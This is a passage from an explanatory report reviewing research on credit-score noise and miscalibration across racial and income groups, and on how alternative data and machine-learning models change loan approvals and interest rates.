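We can't tell from a lower AUC alone how many people lose a mortgage because of it, so Blattner and Nelson estimated the number by modelling a lender. Their lender is much like the one in the previous section, but has two signals of each applicant's risk. One is the credit score, and the other represents everything else the lender knows, such as debts relative to income or a loan officer's impressions.

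Nobody can observe true risk or noise directly, so Blattner and Nelson inferred them from approval rates, scores, defaults and the default rate of borrowers whom lenders only just approved. If a lender's information were worthless, these borderline borrowers would default as often as other approved borrowers. For a given approval rate and spread of risk, the more the lender knows, the more often borderline borrowers default compared with the rest.

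Bank examinations can be used to find these borrowers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. They examine larger banks every two years and smaller ones every five, so the dates have little to do with the local economy. In the year before an examination, banks make more loans in these areas. Blattner and Nelson compared banks due for examination with other banks lending in the same place at the same time, and assumed that the extra loans went to people the bank would normally have narrowly refused. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, its borderline borrowers have a default rate of 30%.

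Among people refinancing their mortgages, borderline minority borrowers had an estimated default rate of 6.9%, against 5.5% for the average approved minority borrower. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3% and 4.2%. Since the borderline rates are similar, lenders do not seem to hold minority applicants to a stricter standard out of dislike. But the estimates are rough. The true rate for borderline minority borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, and the estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8%, is even less certain.

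These default rates help show how much lenders know in total. To separate out the credit score's contribution, Blattner and Nelson looked at how default rates vary with scores. The noisier the scores are, the less people with high and low scores differ in how often they default. They estimate that the standard deviation of score noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The formula in the previous section uses the variance, which is 4.9 times as large.

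For low-income applicants, the standard deviation of the noise is only 1.2 times that of higher-income applicants, although their AUC gap was the larger one. The model's estimates suggest this is because true risk varies much less among low-income applicants (a variance of 4.5, against 21.1 for higher-income applicants). People who differ less are harder to rank even with an equally precise score, so a low AUC doesn't prove that the score is noisy.

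Blattner and Nelson simulated what would happen if the score were as precise for each disadvantaged group as for everyone else. Here, a refusal is wrongful if the applicant's true risk meets the lender's requirement, and an approval is wrongful if it does not.

| Applicants | Score noise | Approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | As estimated | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
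| Minority | Equal to others' | 45.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Low-income | As estimated | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Low-income | Equal to others' | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants, so equal precision would cut the approval gap from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points, or by nearly half. The lender refuses most minority applicants, which means its requirement is above the group's average, and in that case less noise raises approvals. For low-income applicants, the gap narrows by only 0.8 points out of 17.8, and wrongful refusals increase. According to the paper's abstract, disparities for disadvantaged groups would shrink by about half, but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants.

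Another simulation left lenders with only the credit score. Wrongful refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for non-minority applicants. Lenders' other information therefore already makes up for some of the score's weakness.

The main simulation holds fixed the true risks in each group, the applicants, and the quality of lenders' other information. Lenders decide only whether to lend, not what interest rate to charge, and competition keeps them breaking even. They also know how noisy the score is for each applicant. Blattner and Nelson do not identify any data that would make the scores equally precise, and none exist if some of the noise cannot be removed. But the simulation leaves out later benefits. If past refusals keep people's records thin, approving more of them now would improve their records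 in future.

### Scores that are too generous on average

Bakker and colleagues had better information about race because they matched credit files to census records, which contain people's own answers. They also used tax returns to compare people by their parents' income. Their data cover more than 25 million Americans and include VantageScore 4.0, a newer version of the score that Blattner and Nelson tested.

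| Group | Average score, 2020 | Fell 90 days behind in the four years to age 30 | Fell 90 days behind in the four years after scoring 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | 52% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |

The credit score gap between Black and White people is 95 points at age 25 and still 92 points at age 60. Family background makes a similar difference. Adults whose parents were in the poorest fifth average 630, compared with 740 for those with parents in the richest fifth.

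Early missed payments explain most of the gap in credit scores between Black and White people. When Bakker and colleagues reweighted the Black people in their data to have the same history of late payments as White people, the gap shrank by about 65%. Having a parent's credit card on one's record, which can raise a young person's score, explained at most 12% of the gap. The most common missed payments were on bills such as phone, gas and electricity that had gone to debt collectors, rather than on loans.

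One study found that by age 30, Black people averaged 10 accounts and White people 11. This seems to conflict with Blattner and Nelson, who found that minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. But similar averages can hide a difference in how many people have very few accounts, and Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while the other study covers nearly everyone. Both studies found that minority borrowers' records contain more defaults.

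Relative to White people, the score underestimates default among Black people and overestimates it among Asian people. It also underestimates default among people from poor families. Among those who scored 650, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families later fell behind on payments, compared with 43% from the richest fifth. The errors are largest for people in their early to mid twenties, because missed payments become more common in some groups before the scores have had time to reflect them. A short record can therefore make a score too generous as well as noisy.

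VantageScore Solutions, which produces the score, reported in 2022 that it had found no such difference by race. It had no individual data on race, so it used the racial make-up of each ZIP code instead. Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data and got the same result with ZIP codes, but not with the race people reported for themselves. Black and White neighbours in the same ZIP code are given the same value, which hides any difference between them. Albanesi and Vamossy's data also recorded ZIP codes but not race, so their findings about minority borrowers are less certain than those about young people. Earlier work by the Federal Reserve, using records from 2003, is consistent with Bakker and colleagues' results.

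### Why noise and systematic error need different remedies

Suppose a score rates everyone in a group 20 points too high. This is a systematic error, and subtracting 20 points from each score corrects it. The scores already rank people within the group correctly, so no new data are needed. Now suppose the scores are right on average, but each person's score is 50 points too high or too low. No single adjustment can fix that, because some people need a higher score and others a lower one, and only more information about each person can show which.

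Noise and systematic error can be hard to tell apart. As the previous section showed, people with the same noisy signal differ on average if their groups do. So if Black borrowers default more often overall, they will also default more often than White borrowers with the same noisy score, even if the score has no systematic error.

Blattner and Nelson confirmed this in a simulation. They interpret differences in default rates between groups at the same score as possible evidence of noise. In 2021 they reported such differences among the mortgage applicants they studied, although Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the paper as finding no miscalibration. The simulation also shows why AUC is not a sufficient test. Adding a systematic error to minority applicants' scores barely lowered their AUC (0.567, against 0.575 for others), while adding noise lowered it noticeably (0.541, against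 0.572).

Adjusting credit scores for average racial differences in repayment would hurt the group that seems to need help. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if scores took account of everything that race predicts about repayment, the average gap between Black and White people would grow from about 100 points to about 130. The adjustment would lower scores even for the 39 of every 100 Black people with a score of 650 who did not fall seriously behind in the next four years. Their scores may already be too low. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that Black and Hispanic people with spotless records both before and after the score is calculated have lower scores than White people with similar records.

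More precise data could raise the scores of those 39 people but would lower the scores of many of the other 61. Whether this increases approvals depends on how lenders treat the group today. Blattner and Nelson assume that lenders already allow for the average risk of each applicant's group, so that more precise scores only remove noise. A real lender may not lawfully use race in this way. If it takes scores at face value, it is too generous to Black applicants on average, and better data would remove that advantage too. The gain in approvals could then be smaller than eight points. Borderline borrowers in the two groups default at similar rates, which fits Blattner and Nelson's assumption, but those estimates are too rough to confirm it.

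## What changed when lenders added new kinds of data

Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders with more precise scores but did not identify data that would provide that precision. Lenders have tried several kinds, including data on schooling, jobs, bank transactions, phone records and shopping. To measure the effect of such data, a researcher has to estimate how the lender would have decided without them. The studies differ a good deal in how they make this estimate and in whose applications they examine.

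### Education and jobs

Upstart is an American online company that arranges unsecured personal loans, mostly for people consolidating other debts. Besides the credit report, its model uses an applicant's education, type of job, reason for borrowing and the device she applies on. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (*Invisible Primes*, 2022) analysed 770,523 of its loans from 2014 to early 2021, along with applications it refused. The average borrower had a credit score of 654, borrowed $11,700 and paid 22% interest. Upstart supplied the data and employs Carmichael, though the researchers say their agreement with the company protected their independence.

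To represent an ordinary lender, the researchers used a comparison model that Upstart had developed, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's help, for its reports to the bureau. The bureau had reviewed Upstart's main model in 2017 and found no reason for enforcement action at the time, but did not endorse it. The comparison model leaves out the new data and uses logistic regression on more than 1,400 credit-report variables, plus income and loan amount. It turns each predicted risk into an interest rate and refuses anyone whose rate would exceed the legal limit of about 36%. Real lenders' rules can be much cruder. One bank with $200 billion in assets showed the researchers its grid of credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, which would have refused every Upstart borrower with a score below 660.

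According to the published version of *Invisible Primes*, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. According to the 2022 draft, Upstart borrowers with scores below 640 had a 70% chance of refusal under the comparison model. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of rejected applicants and the second is a share of Upstart's borrowers. Suppose that 100 people with low scores apply and the comparison model would accept 10 of them. If Upstart accepts 8 of those 10 and 20 of the other 90, it has approved 22% of the people the model would reject, and those 20 people make up 71% of its low-score borrowers. The smaller figure is the better guide to an applicant's chances, because Upstart also rejects most of the low-score applicants whom the comparison model rejects.

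The borrowers who gained were better educated than the others. Among borrowers with the same credit score, those with an advanced degree were 6.7 percentage points more likely to be people the comparison model would have refused, and those with a college degree were 3.6 points more likely. Borrowers with a thin credit file were 3.2 points more likely to be in this group, but those earning under $55,000 were 10.8 points less likely than better-paid borrowers. This pattern fits the example Di Maggio and colleagues give of a recent graduate in a first job, whose score is low mainly because her credit record is short. It fits less well with the idea that the new data mostly help the poor.

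They also found that the share of gainers was slightly higher, by 2.3 points, in the third of counties with the most minority residents than in the third with the fewest. Because this compares places, it could miss differences between individuals. Bakker and colleagues found racial differences in individual scores that ZIP code averages hid. Education is a sensitive input in any case, because it is correlated with race.

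To see who would probably lose out if every lender adopted Upstart's model, Di Maggio and colleagues compared the people whom only the comparison model would approve with those whom only Upstart's model approved. Among applicants with similar credit reports, the first group was 5.8 years older, 15 percentage points less likely to have a college degree and 14 points less likely to be consolidating debt. Their credit histories were about 10% longer. An older person without a degree who has repaid loans for decades could therefore do worse under Upstart's model.

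Di Maggio and colleagues tested whether these people were riskier than their credit reports suggested by looking at applicants whom Upstart refused but who got a personal loan from another lender within three months. A year after applying, they were more likely than Upstart's borrowers with similar credit reports to have fallen behind on a credit card, by 8.6 percentage points if their credit score was below 660 and by 9.6 if it was higher. This is decent evidence that Upstart's model detects risk that credit reports miss. It isn't conclusive, because the other lenders may have charged more, and a more expensive loan is harder to keep up with.

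The researchers also built up the predictions in steps to estimate how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the model.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit score alone | 0.54 |
| Credit score, income, loan amount and three other facts | 0.58 |
| Comparison model (1,400 credit-report variables) | 0.60 |
| Comparison model plus education, job, loan purpose and device | 0.64 |
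| Upstart's own model | 0.66 |

The new data raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, and Upstart's more flexible model, a random forest, raised it to 0.66. The claim that two-thirds of the gain comes from data is based on these figures, but the split is approximate. The data were added first, and the shares might differ if the model had been changed first. Upstart's own model may also use variables that the fourth model lacks, in which case the data account for more than two-thirds of the gain.

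A bigger worry is that all of these AUCs describe only people to whom Upstart chose to lend. Someone with a low credit score got a loan only if the rest of her application looked good, so the score lost nearly all its power to predict among Upstart's borrowers. Its AUC for those below 660 was 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Among applicants whom Upstart refused, the score worked much as usual, and people with a score of 700 were about 5 percentage points less likely to default on a credit card than people with a score of 620. The table therefore probably understates how well a credit report predicts default and overstates the advantage of the new data. The new data do contain real information, though, since education, type of job and device also predicted later delinquency among refused applicants with scores between 500 and 600, whom Upstart does not serve.

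A loan helps only if the borrower can manage it. Di Maggio and colleagues matched low-score borrowers with similar applicants whom Upstart refused, and found that the borrowers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to fall behind on a credit card in the following year. About 17% of applicants fell behind. Upstart refused anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeded 50%, so the researchers also compared applicants on either side of that limit. About 20% of those just below it got a loan, and none above it did. This comparison gave a much larger drop in credit-card default, 20 points, but the plausible range runs from about zero to 40 points. The true effect is probably closer to the first estimate, since a 20-point drop would exceed the average default rate.

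### The same application at several lenders

Lenders that look at bank accounts may attract different customers from lenders that don't, so a simple comparison of their approval rates would show little about the effect of the data. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing different lenders' decisions on the same application, using a platform that forwards each small-business loan application to several of 111 lenders. The data, from the platform and two other online lending companies, cover about 1.1 million applications and 74,000 loans between 2013 and 2024. The three companies asked to remain anonymous. Some of the data came from a project funded by the US Commerce Department's Minority Business Development Agency.

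The lenders did not report how they made decisions, so Hair and colleagues trained two models to predict each lender's approvals. One relied mainly on the owner's personal credit score, and the other also used information from bank statements, such as deposits, balances and overdrafts. They concluded that a lender used bank data if the second model predicted better, as it did for 70% of lenders. They then checked by hand that these lenders ask applicants for bank statements.

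At lenders that used bank data, the chance of approval for owners under 40, relative to older owners, was 2.4 percentage points higher than at other lenders. This is about an eighth of the average approval rate of about 20%. If lenders without bank data approved 21% of older owners and 18% of younger ones, for example, the estimate implies that the gap at lenders with bank data would be 0.6 points instead of 3. It doesn't show whether those lenders would approve more or less than 21% of older owners.

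The effect occurred mostly among people with middling credit scores. Among owners with low scores, younger and older owners had similar bank accounts. Hair and colleagues conclude that bank data help young owners because lenders rely less on a score that rewards a long history, not because young owners manage their cash better.

Three checks count against the possibility that lenders using bank data simply took more risks with young owners, which would produce the same pattern. The effect was larger at the more cautious lenders. In a random subset of about 46,000 applications, young owners' businesses were no more likely to close if their applications went to lenders with bank data, though closure is only a rough substitute for default, which the platform does not record. At one lending company that assigned applications to its loan officers at random, young owners also did better with the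 officers who relied on bank data.

Hair and colleagues also devised a way to find out who gains when a lender changes its model. They calculate each applicant's predicted risk under the old and new models, then pick out the tenth of applicants whose risk falls the most and the tenth whose risk rises the most. They divide young owners' share of the first group by their share of the second. With bank data added, the ratio was 1.37 for owners under 35. So if young owners made up 20% of the group whose risk rose the most, they made up about 27% of the group whose risk fell the most. For owners under 40 with credit scores below 740, the ratio was 2.1.

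This method counts changes in predicted risk, not in approvals. When Hair and colleagues went back to the platform, they found that the applicants whom bank data should help the most were much more likely to be approved by lenders that used the data. But those it should hurt the most were no less likely to be approved. Hair and colleagues suggest that the scores are biased against the young, so correcting the bias mainly raises scores. They add that new borrowers displace old ones only if the lender is short of money to lend. Another possible reason is that these lenders refuse four in five applications, so approvals have less room to fall.

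### Consumers' bank accounts and the reversal

Zhao and Cochran's study for FinRegLab, which JPMorgan Chase and Capital One paid for, covers consumers instead of businesses and has a less encouraging result for bank data. They used credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019 to simulate how many applicants a lender would approve. With a cutoff of 3%, Zhao and Cochran obtained these approval rates:

| | Credit-bureau data only | Credit-bureau and bank data |
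|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Machine learning | 67.7% | 68.2% |

Bank data raised the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, and machine learning raised it by 2.5. Bank data helped more when a lender started with only a credit score, raising its approval rate by 1.0 point. When machine learning combined the score with the bank data, it ranked applicants better than logistic regression did but raised approvals by only 0.4 points. A better AUC, which measures how well a model ranks applicants, therefore does not guarantee more approvals at a particular cutoff.

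At the 3% cutoff, machine learning on credit-bureau data also reduced the number of approved people who later defaulted by at least 9%. At the higher cutoffs used by lenders to riskier customers, approvals rose less and sometimes fell, while the number of approved people who later defaulted fell by more. Adding bank data had the same pattern of effects, but they were smaller.

Theory predicts this kind of reversal, because better data should raise approvals at a strict lender and lower them at a lenient one. But in the bell-curve version of the theory, the switch comes when the lender accepts half its applicants, and here the better model still raised approvals at a lender that accepted 65%.

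Skewed risks can account for this. Suppose that the average applicant has a 4% risk of default and that the lender's predictions follow an exponential curve, in which most people are close to zero and a few are far above the average. A better model then spreads the predictions further apart while keeping the average at 4%. (The sharper predictions in this invented example are 4% times the square of a standard bell-curve variable.)

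| Cutoff | Approved with the coarser predictions | Approved with the sharper predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 53% | 61% |
| 5% | 71% | 74% |
| 7% | 83% | 81% |

The gain shrinks as the cutoff rises and becomes a loss at a cutoff of about 6.2%, where the lender accepts about 79% of applicants. So when risks are skewed, better predictions can lead a lender to accept more applicants even if it already accepts well over half.

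Zhao and Cochran's results for one group are a sharper test. If a group's average risk is above every cutoff, better data should raise its approvals at each one. People with recent black marks on their credit records, such as missed payments, are presumably such a group, and their approvals rose consistently across the cutoffs, by particularly large amounts. People whom only Upstart's model approves also tend to have low scores, while those whom only the comparison model approves tend to have higher ones. Both studies support the prediction that extra information helps the groups that lenders mostly refuse.

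The reversal affects the people optimists most want to help, because someone with a poor record usually applies to a lender with a high cutoff. Better data may lead that lender to approve fewer people. Many of those it newly rejects would have defaulted, but some would have repaid.

### Why one study credits the data and another the model

Di Maggio and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the improvement at Upstart to data. In Zhao and Cochran's study, bank data accounts for between 11% and 14% of the gain in AUC, depending on whether one adds it before or after changing the model.

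Part of the difference comes from how well credit reports already ranked borrowers, since new data can add more where that ranking is poor. The credit-report model had an AUC of only 0.60 among Upstart's borrowers, against 0.87 in Zhao and Cochran's sample, which leaned towards people with high scores and high incomes. The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports a similar contrast among Upstart's own customers. The gains for people with thin files and low scores came mainly from the new data, while the more sophisticated model added most for people with more extensive credit reports.

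The kind of data probably matters too. A person who often overdraws her bank account may also pay her cards late, so a credit report contains some of the same information as a bank statement, but nothing about her degree or her employer. Neither study tested the other's data, so they don't show how much bank records would have added at Upstart, or how much schooling would have added in the FinRegLab sample.

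### Phones and purchases

Upstart's device data are an example of what researchers call a digital footprint, the traces people leave by visiting a website or using an app. Tobias Berg and colleagues introduced digital footprints into credit research by studying customers of a German online retailer. They used data such as each customer's device type, operating system, email provider and writing style. A model that combined these data with credit scores had an AUC of 0.734. But 94% of the customers had a credit score, so the result is mostly about people whom a lender could already assess.

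A study in Mexico tested similar data on a harder case, people without credit scores. Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, worked with RappiCard, a credit-card company that a large bank and the delivery app Rappi jointly own. According to an earlier version by Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), 686,277 people in the sample applied for a card without a credit score between November 2020 and November 2022, and RappiCard accepted 136,062 of them under simple rules of its own. Chioda and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on those who used their cards. They defined default as falling more than 60 days behind on payments, rather than the usual 90. RappiCard supplied the data, and the funders included the US government's aid agency and the Gates Foundation.

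The model's AUC was 0.752. When Chioda and colleagues removed the digital footprint, it fell by 0.044, and when they removed the record of purchases, it fell by 0.028. A score based on mobile phone records contributed 0.009, and information about the applicant's neighbourhood contributed almost nothing. In slides from March 2025, they reported newer results from about 155,000 cards, with an AUC of 0.796. Without the footprint, the AUC fell to 0.672, so the model had come to depend far more on it.

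The purchase data have their own thin-file problem. In the newer results, the model's AUC was 0.850 for people who had ordered through the app at least 27 times and 0.741 for those who had ordered at most twice. Collecting a new kind of record does not remove the disadvantage of having a thin file, and it can shift that disadvantage to people who don't use the app much.

The average interest rate on these cards was 78% a year, and lenders in this market often charge newcomers a similar rate regardless of their individual risk. About 22% of cardholders fell seriously behind within twelve months.

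Chioda and colleagues also trained separate models for men and women. Under a single model, which already had access to each person's sex, 54.2% of women would have passed a cutoff of 20%. With separate models, 57.7% of women would have passed, while the share of men barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.6%. The overall AUC fell from 0.752 to 0.750, and the default rate among those who passed rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. They conclude that a lender could accept more women at no meaningful cost.

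The study's figures suggest that, among the roughly 24,600 people in the test, the separate models would have let in about 300 more cardholders and led to about 85 more defaults. That is a default rate of about 28% on the net addition, above the 20% cutoff. Rounding in the published figures makes this estimate uncertain, but the rate is unlikely to be below 20%. The separate model also ranked women slightly less accurately than the single one, with an AUC of 0.740 against 0.744. The extra approvals therefore came from lower predictions of women's risk, not from telling good and bad payers apart more accurately.

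Blattner and Nelson found that separate models for minority and other applicants barely changed the AUC, but this doesn't necessarily mean that separate models make little difference. In the Mexican study, women's approvals rose by 3.5 points while the AUC hardly moved. American law would not allow lenders to use separate models in real lending decisions. Mexican rules are different, and since 2021 they have required banks to set aside different reserves for loans to women and to men.

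Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether new data work as well for people without a credit history. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2019), Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen predicted repayment of phone-credit loans from how borrowers used their phones, in a South American country where 85% of borrowers had a credit record. The fifth of borrowers with the highest predicted risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the lowest. According to Chioda and colleagues' summary of the final version, the AUC was 0.719 for people with no credit history and 0.708 for people with one, even though the predictions for the second group also used credit-bureau data.

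Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite at an Indian online lender, using call logs, other phone data and bank statements. The AUC was 0.674 for people without a credit history and 0.738 for people with one. The higher figure also reflects credit-bureau data, which accounts for part of the difference. A second Indian study, by Kumar Rishabh, used payment records and got an AUC of about 0.70 for both bank and online loans, but 95% of those borrowers had credit scores.

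Comparing AUCs across countries is risky because they depend on how much the borrowers differ from one another as well as on the data. In two Chinese studies of online lending, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.607 from phone calls, app use and credit history, and Yiping Huang and colleagues got 0.841 from property, business type and borrowing records for small firms. This difference doesn't show that property records are a better signal than phone calls, since the borrowers and the loans were different.

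### Who was in the samples

| Study | Borrowers | Share with a credit score | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Personal loans, US | 100% | 0.66 |
| Zhao and Cochran | Consumer credit accounts, US | Few had little or no credit history | 0.89 |
| Berg and colleagues | Online purchases, Germany | 94% | 0.73 |
| Björkegren and Grissen | Phone credit, South America | 85% | 0.71 |
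| Agarwal and colleagues | Online loans, India | 63% | 0.74 with credit history, 0.67 without |
| Chioda and colleagues | Credit cards, Mexico | 0% | 0.75 |

The American studies in the table are poor evidence about the 32 million adults who have no credit score. Di Maggio and colleagues dropped loans to people without one, and Upstart required a score of at least 600. The average borrower in their data had 18 accounts and 11 years of credit history, so the study mostly covers people who were already in the credit system and had unimpressive scores. Di Maggio and colleagues think the same data would probably identify people without scores who would repay, which is a reasonable guess, but their sample cannot test it. Hair and colleagues studied business owners whose applications included a personal credit score, and FinRegLab's sample contained few people with little or no credit history.

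The results may understate the benefit for people without credit scores. Lenders usually reject them or treat them as very risky, so almost any informative signal would be an improvement. The Upstart finding that data mattered most for people with thin files is consistent with this. But someone with no credit record may also have an irregular cash income, a basic phone and no bank account, in which case the new records would be as empty as the old ones. Only 37% of Mexicans have a bank account, so a lender there that relied on bank data would miss most of the people it hoped to reach.

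The Mexican sample is the best available evidence about people without scores, but it is a selective group. Everyone in it had an account with a delivery app, when about a quarter of the country's phone users had any such app installed, and their average age was 25. RappiCard had accepted only a fifth of its applicants without a score, and Chioda and colleagues could observe repayment only for those. Their model might rank the other four-fifths equally well, or much worse.

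Chioda and colleagues propose two ways to help settle this. Governments or trade associations could require online lenders to disclose what share of their borrowers already had a credit score when they applied. Lenders could also give cards to a random sample of the applicants a model would reject, then see how many repay. RappiCard planned to do this once it had started using the model.

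## How sharper prediction changes prices and who gains

Most of the studies in the previous section count approvals. Lenders also use their predictions to set interest rates, so a better model changes what people pay even if the lender would have approved them anyway. Some people will pay less and others more, and the lender may keep part of the gain.

### Why some people must look riskier

Suppose a lender's old model gives 100 applicants a 4% risk and is well calibrated, so four of them will default. A better model can separate the safer applicants from the riskier ones, but four will still default, so its predictions must also average 4%. If it lowers one applicant's predicted risk, it has to raise someone else's.

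Fuster and colleagues state a general version of this as a lemma. They compare a simple model with a more flexible one that can fit every pattern the simple model can, and more. If both are fitted to minimize squared error, the more flexible model's predictions have the same average but are more spread out. The lemma also covers adding new variables, because a model with extra variables can still fit every pattern it could fit without them. The average stays the same for the population as a whole, so one group's average can rise as long as the average for others falls.

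The invented example below shows how this changes prices. Each of the four borrowers represents many people with identical records, and the rates come from the break-even formula used for Ana's loan.

| Borrower | Old prediction | Old rate | New prediction | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 4% | 6.7% | 2% | 5.3% |
| Carl | 4% | 6.7% | 6% | 8.1% |
| Dina | 10% | 11.1% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Ed | 10% | 11.1% | 15% | 15.3% |
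| Average | 7% | 8.9% | 7% | 9.0% |

The average risk stays at 7%, but the average interest rate rises slightly. Only borrowers who repay their loans pay the full interest, so as risk grows the lender has to collect more from fewer people, and the break-even rate rises faster than the risk. The lender makes no extra profit, since it still breaks even on each borrower.

When a lender uses a cutoff, a higher average rate can mean that it has accepted people it used to refuse. If it refuses anyone above 8%, it lends to Bea and Carl at 6.7% under the old model and also to Dina under the new one. The average rate among borrowers then rises to 6.9%, even though Dina now gets a loan and Bea pays less.

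### Simulated prices for 9.4 million mortgages

Fuster and colleagues measured these effects on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They linked application records, which include race and income, to data on each loan's terms and later payments, and counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell 90 days behind within three years. They compared a logistic regression with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Neither model used race.

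The models used the same data and differed only in method, so the results don't show how bank transactions or education records would affect prices. The random forest raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.863, about a third of the gain that Zhao and Cochran got from machine learning on credit-bureau data.

To turn predictions into prices, Fuster and colleagues assumed that competition makes lenders charge the break-even rate. Their formula resembles the one above but accounts for higher rates making default more likely by increasing payments. Suppose that every percentage point of interest adds half a point to the chance of default. Someone whose risk would be 10% on an interest-free loan then has a break-even rate of 20%, at which her risk is also 20%. Someone whose risk starts above about 17% can't get a loan at all, because raising the rate causes so many extra defaults that the lender can't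 break even at any rate.

Borrowers who pay higher rates also tend to be riskier in ways the data don't record, which makes the effect of rates on default look larger than it is. Fuster and colleagues scaled down their raw estimate because earlier research suggested it was about 1.7 times too large.

They presented the following results in September 2020. The average rates are in percentage points above or below the average mortgage rate in the same quarter, and the spread is the standard deviation of rates within the group.

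| Group | Accepted: logistic regression | Accepted: random forest | Average rate: logistic regression | Average rate: random forest | Spread: logistic regression | Spread: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 | 0.274 | 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
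| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.365 | 0.461 |

The random forest accepted slightly more people in every group. The approval gap between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, while the gap for Hispanic borrowers stayed at 4.7.

But the gap in interest rates between Black and White borrowers widened from 10.5 to 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers widened from 5.2 to 8.2. The extra 4.5 basis points for Black borrowers would cost about $90 a year on a $200,000 mortgage, which is not much for an average borrower.

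Rates changed more for individuals than the averages show. The spread of rates grew by 0.096 points among Black borrowers and 0.081 among Hispanic borrowers, which is 1.6 and 1.35 times the 0.060 increase among White borrowers. Among people whom both models accepted, the spread grew by 0.06 for Black and Hispanic borrowers together, about twice the 0.03 increase for White and Asian borrowers, though rounding makes that ratio rough.

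Some of the rise in average rates among Black and Hispanic borrowers comes from newcomers, as in Dina's case. Those whom only the random forest accepted paid one percentage point more than the market average. Among borrowers whom both models accepted, the average rate rose by only about one basis point for Black and Hispanic borrowers and fell by about two for White and Asian borrowers. So most of the widening of the gap between the groups' average rates would have happened even if nobody had gained or lost a loan.

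Everyone in the data had already obtained a mortgage. The "refused" borrowers are those a simulated lender would have turned away, so the study can't show what machine learning would do for people whom real lenders refused. The data also come from the years just after the financial crisis, when American lenders were unusually cautious. The direction of the results seems more reliable than the size of the gaps.

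### Fitting the curve or guessing the group

A more flexible model can raise a group's predicted risk in two ways. It can fit the true relation between permitted variables and default more closely, which Fuster and colleagues call flexibility. It can also infer a protected characteristic from those variables, which they call triangulation.

Suppose that among 100 borrowers, 25 barely use their credit cards, 50 use them moderately and 25 borrow up to the limit. Moderate users default 2% of the time, and people at either extreme 6%. A model that can fit only a straight line to this pattern predicts 4% for everyone, while a flexible model predicts 2% for moderate users and 6% for the rest. If 40 of group A's 60 members are moderate users, and 10 of group B's 40 members are, the flexible model lowers group A's average predicted risk to 3.3% and raises group B's to 5%. These changes come only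 from differences in card use, since two people with the same card use have the same true risk and get the same prediction, whichever group they belong to.

Now suppose that card use has no effect on default, and that members of group B default 5% of the time and members of group A 3.3%, for some other reason. The straight-line model again predicts 4% for everyone. People at the extremes of card use default more often than moderate users because most of them belong to group B, so the flexible model predicts 4.3% for them and 3.7% for moderate users. A member of group A who barely uses her card now has a predicted risk of 4.3%, although her true risk is 3.3%, because the model treats card use as a rough guide to group membership.

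To separate the two effects, Fuster and colleagues added each borrower's race to the logistic regression, then replaced the regression with a random forest that also used race. Inferring race from other variables cannot improve predictions more than including race directly, so the gain from adding race is an upper limit on triangulation's contribution. Adding race accounted for 8% of the total improvement in AUC, and switching to the random forest accounted for 92%. When they made the changes in the opposite order, race accounted for 10%.

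Race's contribution is less stable on another measure, precision, which reflects the share of borrowers flagged as likely defaulters who do default. Race supplied 31% of the improvement in precision when it was added first and 6% when it was added last.

They also trained models to predict from the same facts whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. They described the random forest as strikingly better at this than logistic regression, but its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.753 against 0.749. Its R², the share of variation a model explains, was noticeably higher but still only 8%.

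Accuracy is an imperfect guide to prices, though. Race could add little to a model's overall accuracy simply because few borrowers belong to the affected groups, while still changing those borrowers' rates a good deal. The published version of the study deals with this by splitting the price effects as well, and Fuster and colleagues attribute the widening in rates mainly to flexibility. If they are right, preventing a model from guessing race would remove only a small part of the gap. (The next section covers what lenders can do about proxies.)

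### Prices that risk does not explain

In the simulation, lenders charge people more only if they are riskier. Real lenders can charge two equally risky people different rates, and *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that American mortgage lenders do. The study covered loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, had packaged into securities. The two companies guarantee these loans and charge lenders for the default risk, using a price list based mainly on credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender pays the same for credit risk on two borrowers in the same cell of that list, so credit risk gives it no reason to charge one of them more.

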